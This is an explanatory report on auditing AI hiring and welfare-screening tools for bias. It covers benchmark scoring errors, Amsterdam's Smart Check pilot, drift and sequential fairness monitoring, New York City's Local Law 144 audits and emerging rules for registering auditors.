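| **Silent no-op:** the edit never reaches the test | On two benchmarks, changes to the answer labels never appeared in the prompt the scoring program used | The auditor changes the name in a field the tool doesn't read, and finds no gap |
| **Extraction artefact:** the program misreads the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | A script reads "I would not reject her" as a rejection |
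| **Non-faithful scoring:** the program breaks the benchmark's scoring rules | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The script swaps "interview" and "reject", which reverses the gap |
| **Broken pairing:** the analysis separates each original from its edited copy | The margin of error was unreliable | The auditor compares men and women as unrelated groups |
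| **Metric mismatch:** one measure has opposite meanings on different benchmarks | An unchanged answer could mean a fair model or a useless test | A tool that interviews everyone passes the name test |

To address the last problem, the auditor can also test a change that should affect the result. If deleting a required qualification from a CV also makes no difference, the tool is probably not processing the CV properly, and its equal treatment of names is not good evidence that it is fair.

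Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing another fault. The program searched for the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common answer. The results looked plausible until the researchers inspected the individual scores.

The study proposes six checks to complete before anyone uses such an audit as evidence, and recommends publishing a log of every error found and how it changed the figures. None of its ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals, so this result does not show whether the benchmarks are valid. The study is small and its list of errors is incomplete, but it does show why an auditor should read a sample of raw inputs and outputs before trusting a summary table.

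### Systems with search, tools and several models

Many applications search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Others let the model use tools, for example to send an email, or pass its answer to a second model. The whole system can fail even when each step works correctly on its own.

Suppose 1,250 men and 1,250 women apply to the call-centre company, and a search program picks 300 of the men's CVs and 200 of the women's for the language model to read. The model recommends half of each group. A test of the model alone would show equal treatment, but the system as a whole has recommended 12% of the men and 8% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that reordering search results is unlikely to correct fully for bias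 in the initial results.

Davis and colleagues suggest looking for faults between a system's components, between the system and its surroundings, and between separate systems. They borrow from aviation the principle that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system. For the hiring tool, the auditor would submit complete applications through the normal entry point and follow each one to the final email. Saved results from each stage would then show where any gap began. If the tool can take actions, the auditor also needs the log of those actions, because a model can write "refer to recruiter" while the software sends a rejection.

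Ordinary users can help find problems, but they also miss some. Rezk and colleagues ran three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine. The participants raised concerns about trust and representation that standard measures don't cover. They also failed to notice deliberate manipulation of the results, partly because the search engine had seemed so competent earlier in the session.

### Singapore's pilot with deployed applications

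Singapore announced a trial for testing complete applications in February 2025, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). The trial matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes applications including a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the report is evidence about how to test such applications, not how well they worked.

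Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Testers could use standard benchmarks to check for general risks, such as offensive content, but not to check whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. They used old records, made up realistic cases or had a language model write questions, and most had a few hundred cases in the end. For the candidate-screening tool, the testers calculated impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined.

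The hospital's application shows the value of testing a system's intermediate steps as well as its final output. The application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for a check-up. The testers compared the final text with an expert's version. They also checked the extracted facts, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether the recommendation followed. If the recommendation is wrong, these two extra tests show whether the software misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. They need only simple scripts, which are easier to check than a language model acting as judge.

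Most of the testers used language models as judges anyway, because people could not read everything. Experts checked samples of the scores. They also had to define what a good answer was, since a general quality score can treat every fact as equally important. A wrong polyp count, for example, may make a whole colonoscopy summary unacceptable. Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it.

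It takes about 92,000 independent random prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many would catch the failure only 63% of the time. Few audits can run 92,000 prompts, so testers also search for failures by writing difficult or hostile prompts. These can reveal a failure, but the share that trigger it does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it.

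## Testing again after repairs and in use

A repair changes the system, so the first audit's results no longer apply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) has auditors check whether an organisation's steps to address bias worked, which means testing again. The new test should cover every group, because a repair that helps one group can harm another.

The retest should also use fresh data, because the records a vendor used to choose a repair will make it look more effective than it is. Applications that arrived after the repair are the safest choice.

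| Repair | What it changes | What the new test should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | The records the model learns from | Old unfair decisions repeated in the new records |
| Reweighting | How much each record counts in training | Errors that have moved to another group |
| New label | What the model predicts | Bias in the new label |
| New threshold | How many people the tool selects | More errors of the opposite kind |
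| Withdrawal | Who or what makes the decision | Bias in the process that replaces the tool |

Sometimes the only option left is to withdraw the system. Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients* describes a Dutch municipality that used a model to select welfare recipients for review. The municipality stopped developing an improved version because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were related to nationality or origin.

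### How reweighting moves errors

Reweighting leaves every label as it is but makes some records count more than others in training. Each record's weight is

P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

In the hiring records, recruiters chose 1,000 of 4,000 men and 600 of 4,000 women. If hiring had nothing to do with sex, they would have chosen 800 of each. Each hired man therefore gets a weight of 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8, and each hired woman 800 ÷ 600, or 1.33. Rejected men get 1.07 and rejected women 0.94. In the weighted data, recruiters hired 20% of each sex.

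Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated how reweighting affects a model that looks for cases of a condition. In one set-up, a minority made up 20% of the population and had the condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates (the share of cases missed), but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

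Reweighting harms small groups most because it pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which depends mainly on the largest group. When the group with more cases was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2.0 points.

The simulated labels were all correct, so the result may not apply where labels are wrong. If recruiters unfairly rejected well-qualified women, for example, raising women's scores may correct that error. An auditor therefore needs evidence about whether the labels are correct, as well as each group's error rates before and after the repair.

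### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam reweighted its Smart Check model and then tried it on real welfare applicants. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which applications needed investigation. Caseworkers already made these decisions, but more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigator can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and payments may be late in the meantime.

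The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and to find a real problem in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much have to pay it back, which can leave them in debt.

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. Its 15 inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an employee who checked whether they needed investigation. A second employee then investigated, and a third made the final decision.

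The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The city admitted that the label, "investigation-worthy", was partly a matter of opinion. The cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

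### Bias before and after the reweighting

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the first model's results by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
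| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, and the last shows the reverse. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

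The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

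The reweighting had not helped men. Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened this gap. The city had never checked results for parents, so it began the pilot without knowing this.

### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in the 2023 pilot. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's own Algorithm Register entry, gives April to July.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

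The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

The rise in investigations probably occurred because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Over half the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, so the model would predict too many of them. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a 22% difference would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men, that would happen about 3% of the time.

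The pilot's design made these questions harder to answer because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening. The city could compare the model's results only with the caseworkers' earlier work. If caseworkers had kept screening a random fifth of the applications, the city could have seen whether the applicants had changed or the model had failed.

Outsiders know this much because Amsterdam released the model and ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on records it could not legally share. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the main results held.

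### Why the city stopped, and who agreed

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was growing. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

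Some of the designers did not think the results were a reason to give up. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, but wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions had shown bias in the city's own tests. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, now rules out using AI to assess welfare applicants.

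The critics had objected before there were any results. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against groups defined by more than one trait, such as migrant women. He also rejected the idea of judging people by data about others' past behaviour. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the money might have been better spent on staff who talk to people in need.

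Berkers's point is strong, because ending the pilot did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. But it does not justify keeping a model that was no better than they were at finding errors. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. An auditor who recommends withdrawing a tool should also recommend a date for testing whatever replaces it.

### A monitoring plan

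A system that passes its tests can still get worse in use. GAO distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from model drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. The call-centre company would see data drift if more experienced people started applying, and model drift if experience stopped predicting who does the job well.

For every application, the hiring tool's log should record the date, the model version, the threshold, the inputs, the score, the recruiter's decision and any later outcome, such as a supervisor's rating. GAO also expects a record of each correction, with the reason for it and its effect.

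How often to check depends on how quickly conditions change and how much harm a wrong output does. A reasonable schedule for the hiring tool would be:

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Every month | Missing answers, applicant mix, scores and selection rates by group |
| Every six months | Missed candidates, using a random sample of rejected applicants |
| Before a new model, threshold or questionnaire goes live | All the original tests |
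| Before use in another country or for another job | All the original tests, on local applicants |
| After a serious complaint or a breach of a limit | The group and stage concerned |

The plan should name a person who can switch the tool off the same day, and a deputy. Neither should have sales or hiring targets that depend on the tool. The plan should state which results require switching the tool off and how recruiters will handle applications afterwards. GAO asks organisations to decide in advance when and how they would retire a system, partly because a tool can become unnecessary while it still works.

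### Measuring drift with one number

Banks have long had to check their models before the outcomes are known, since it can take a year to find out who defaults on a loan. Many use the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of people in each category:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the call-centre company's applicants have become more experienced:

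| Experience | Training data | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 2 to 5 years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 5 years | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The usual rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift, so 0.06 would not cause concern. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) argues that such rules are hard to justify statistically. Chance would produce an index this high roughly a fifth of the time with only 50 new applicants, but almost never with 2,500. In the larger group, the change would be real even though the index is "low".

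A low index can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the tool used to shortlist 25% of applicants of every age. It now shortlists only 10 of the 100 applicants aged 50 or over, but 225 of the 900 younger ones. The impact ratio for older applicants has dropped from 1 to 0.40. But the share of all applicants it shortlists has only fallen from 25% to 23.5%, which gives an index of about 0.001. The company would notice the harm only if it calculated selection rates by age.

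The index also does not show whether a change matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for marketing. A model that counts enquiries may then rate each person as riskier because they have one more enquiry on file, although nobody's finances have changed. Conversely, if the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes, the index stays at zero while the predictions get worse.

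### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the company tests each month's selection rates for a gap between men and women, and raises an alarm when a gap at least that large would have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Even if the tool is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, because repeated tests add chances for error just as testing many groups does. Combining each month's data with the data from earlier months lowers that figure but does not solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), an ordinary test meant to limit false alarms to 10% quickly exceeded that limit when researchers monitored the results continuously.

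A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that the tool is unfair. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and the auditor takes applicants in pairs, one man and one woman. After each pair,

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

A result is 1 for a shortlisted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The auditor can change the size of the bet, λ, over time but must set it before seeing the next pair. If λ is always 0.2, the stake is multiplied by 1.2 when only the man is shortlisted and by 0.8 when only the woman is. Otherwise, it stays the same.

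If the tool selects both sexes at the same rate, the gambler should gain nothing on average, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every pair, report a gap if it reaches 20, and still keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%. After 40 pairs that favoured the man and 18 that favoured the woman, the stake would be 1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8¹⁸, or about 26, which is enough to report a gap.

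Chugg and colleagues compared this betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. Making each successive test stricter mostly fixed that but delayed the detection of real bias, which the betting test usually found sooner. The betting test also worked when an unfair model replaced a fair one partway through, although it may miss a gap that soon closes.

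A company may want an alarm only for gaps above some tolerance, such as five percentage points. The time needed then depends on how far the true gap is from the tolerance. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of applicants required. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed a test that can end with "complies", "violates" or no conclusion. For models close to the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before the test reached a conclusion. The monitoring plan should include a next step for such cases, such as collecting data for three more months.

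### Testing the tool and the reviewer together

Companies often say that a human makes the final decision, but people can add bias as well as remove it. In the Dutch student-grant case, hand selection widened the gap more than the score did. Suppose the hiring tool now recommends men and women equally, and recruiters can overrule it:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Tool recommends | 60 | 60 |
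| Recruiters remove | 6 | 18 |
| Recruiters add | 10 | 2 |
| Final shortlist | 64 (32%) | 44 (22%) |

The tool's impact ratio is 1, but the final shortlist's is 0.69, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. To find out whether the recruiters had good reasons, the auditor can give the 36 overruled applications, mixed with others, to new recruiters who see neither the score nor the applicant's sex.

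Recruiters can also trust the tool too much, which is known as automation bias. Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained its staff to prevent this, but those steps don't show whether it succeeded. An auditor can test for automation bias directly by giving two groups of recruiters the same 20 invented applications and showing only one group the tool's scores, which have been made deliberately wrong, such as a 35 for an excellent candidate. If the group that sees the scores misjudges 14 of the 20 applications and the other group misjudges only four, the scores are misleading the recruiters, and their review offers little protection against the tool's mistakes.

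Such tests show behaviour at one moment. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, used five years of real decisions to examine differences between groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. The call-centre company could do the same with its logs. It should also repeat the test with wrong scores after each major update, because recruiters who learned to distrust one version of the tool may keep overruling a better one.

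## Reporting findings and checking the auditors

People who were not present for an audit must rely on its report, so the report needs enough detail for them to check the conclusion and see how widely it applies. The last column of the table below shows how much of this detail employers must publish under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its rules, which cover bias audits of hiring tools.

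| The report should state | Why a reader needs it | Must a New York summary include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | The result applies only to what the auditor tested | Only the date the employer began using the tool |
| Use | A result for one job may not hold for another | No |
| Data source and period | Old data may not resemble today's applicants | The source, but not expressly the period |
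| Exclusions | Leaving out a group can improve the result | Yes, for groups below 2% of the data |
| Missing data | People of unknown sex or ethnicity could change the ratio | Yes, the number of people |
| Methods and counts | A reader can repeat the calculation | Yes, counts, rates and ratios |
| Uncertainty | A gap, or the lack of one, may be due to chance | No |
| Limits | Silence about a question can look like a good result | No |
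| The auditor's name and interests | Whoever pays may influence the result | No |
| Management's reply | It shows what the organisation disputes and what it will repair | No |

Printed counts let readers catch errors, as an invented audit included as a model in the city's own rules shows. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, and gives an impact ratio of 0.97. Another table splits the same applicants by sex and lists only 395 Hispanic men and women, 172 of them selected. The 13 extra people in the first table cannot account for 32 extra selections, so one table must be wrong. The smaller figures match the example's totals for men and women, and they give a ratio of 0.84.

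### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the vendor retrains the hiring tool without career gaps, and the auditor tests the new version on applicants who arrived afterwards. The draft report ends with "The tool is free of bias." No audit could support that sentence, because no auditor can test every group, every job and every kind of bias. A supportable finding would read:

> From July to December, version 4.3 of the tool, at a threshold of 60, shortlisted 140 of 500 women (28%) and 180 of 600 men (30%) who applied for call-centre posts. The impact ratio is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.12. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and depending on how many of them are women, the ratio could be as low as 0.85. The auditor did not examine ethnicity, age or disability, or whether the scores predict performance in the job.

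To get the interval, the auditor divides and multiplies the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √[1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂])

where a and b are the numbers of women and men shortlisted, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who applied. The ratio for these applicants passes the four-fifths rule, but the interval extends below 0.8. The auditor therefore can't promise that the tool would pass with many more applicants.

If the company disagrees with the finding, its reply should appear next to it. The company should not get to edit the finding itself.

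### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them how to ask for another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.

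A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting separately.

Under the city's rules, the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. Suppose the call-centre company operated in New York and told its recruiters to give the score no more weight than their own reading of the CV. The software rejected most low-scoring applicants before a recruiter had opened their applications, so for them the score was the only factor. An employer that checked only its written policy could honestly but wrongly conclude that the law didn't cover its tool.

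The audit covers only sex, ethnicity and the two combined. It does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool finds people who can do the job. There is also no minimum ratio. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this result would have met its duties under Local Law 144, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

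### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a completed audit off its website because of the legal risk. Some employers may have sent their notices by email, or posted documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these explanations are breaches, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies, so researchers cannot calculate how many employers fail to comply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null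 compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations, at $1,500 a day, would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help the person suing. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

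### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city has no central repository of audits, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants ("historical data" under the law). An auditor may pool these records from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide differences between companies, since employers set different thresholds. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

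Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 whatever the tool does. Such an audit tests the random number generator. In other reports, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. (For the remaining 9%, the researchers could not identify the type of data.)

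Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", results that appear more than once and seem to come from the same analysis. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results for tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicates. Pooling could explain this without any breach of the rules, but a reader who counts the four reports as separate evidence will be misled.

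In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing ethnic groups, or combinations of ethnicity and sex, and none came from comparing men with women. In the 13 separate reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Both results can be true because one audit contains many ratios, and the chance of at least one low ratio rises with their number. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56%. This is only a rough comparison, because ratios within an audit are not independent. Neither the 53% nor the 96% is an estimate of how many tools discriminate, especially as missing answers could push many more ratios below 0.8.

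Many reports also left out basic facts or got them wrong:

- The date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires, was missing for 86% of the audits.
- The job was missing for 62%, although the law doesn't require it.
- At least one ratio was above 1 in 54%, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one selected most often.

Some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

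Some of the weakest reports drew confident conclusions. One audit used only test data, but its dashboard marked every result green. A vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

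### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She also reported few complaints and promised an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

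The State Comptroller examined this approach in an audit published in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance, particularly since applicants may not know that an employer used a tool.

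The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI, which sells these audits. The department could have consulted the city's technology office but had largely not done so.

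The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how people can complain, track complaints, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt add that the department might still review selected cases. These refusals weaken the rest of the reply, because when an employer posts nothing, applicants who never learn about the tool are unlikely to complain.

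The department gained a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists what people can report and links to a complaint form. The duties had not changed as of August 2026, according to a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A good test of the new approach would be whether the department asks employers with no posted audit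 to explain why.

### Who checks the auditors

Local Law 144 has no accreditation scheme, so no outside body checks auditors' competence before they can work. Anyone who meets the city's definition of independence can perform the audit. Certifiers of AI management systems face more requirements, because ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules on their competence and conflicts of interest.

The city's definition excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also excludes an auditor who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But it doesn't prevent the employer or vendor from choosing and paying the auditor, and an auditor could accept a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends. The market is also small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and three of them produced more than half of the reports.

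Liability could make auditors more careful. A client can usually sue an auditor who breaks their contract, but a rejected job applicant has no such contract and will find it much harder to sue. Local Law 144's main duties fall on employers and employment agencies, so an employer can face a fine for relying on a bad audit while the firm that produced it faces none.

A public register lets anyone look up an auditor, report misconduct and see whether the auditor is still allowed to work, which neither contracts nor private accreditation guarantees. This depends on the register's operator investigating complaints and removing auditors who break the rules.

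### California's two auditor laws

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors will have to give the client a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can investigate violations, remove auditors and refer cases to the attorney general.

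Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements under certain conditions, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board must investigate and report back.

The second law, *SB 813* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. It sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, and provides for working groups to help identify safety standards. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a voluntary framework. Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026 that requires annual third-party audits of major frontier AI developers.

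An early version of SB 813 gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The strongest objection to the bill is that, under this version, someone harmed by a certified system could have lost the right to compensation because an auditor made a mistake. McNerney's summary of the enacted law includes no such immunity. A later draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards. A voluntary framework puts less pressure on companies, and those with the most to hide can stay out of it.

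The state agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that, but university researchers and small specialist firms might not be able to.

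The independence rules also became weaker on one point. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with a client within 12 months of the audit, while the official summary of the final version mentions only a ban during the audit. New York's rules have much the same gap. Registration also doesn't prove skill, since the summary mentions no exam or minimum training. Customers will still be able to use the register to check who an auditor is and whether the state has removed them.

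### The UK's voluntary approach

The UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. As a first step, a group of professional bodies, standards organisations and others is to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. These could later become the basis for certifying or registering auditors. The government also promised £11 million for developing new assurance methods. Defining the skills first avoids licensing auditors before anyone has agreed what competence means, which is a risk in California. But a voluntary code does not require companies to commission audits or to give auditors access to the data.

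### The case that mandatory audits breed empty compliance

Critics call an audit that mainly serves to make a company look good "audit-washing". They also worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the version of the model that gives the best figures. They argue against mandatory audits because a law that demands an audit but no particular result rewards employers for buying the cheapest one that satisfies the rules. An employer with an alarming ratio can also redefine the tool's role so that the law no longer applies. The public then sees mostly good results and may trust hiring tools more than if the law did not exist. Early news coverage of New York's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of this, since it described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law does not require.

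But most of these faults come from particular rules, which lawmakers can change. Gerchick and colleagues severely criticize New York's audits, but they also propose better ones. Under their proposal, employers would file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones available. Each audit would follow a standard format and give the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data covers. It would also cover more characteristics than sex and ethnicity.

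New York's experience supports the reply on one point. After public comments on two drafts, the city's final rules added a requirement to report how many people were of unknown sex or ethnicity. Researchers later used that number to show how little some of the published ratios proved, a weakness that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

The same kind of change could address null compliance. Suppose every large employer had to file a yearly statement of whether it uses a scoring tool and how much weight the score carries. Anyone could then see which employers had broken the rule by not filing, and investigators could check the filed statements against the logs to look for false ones.

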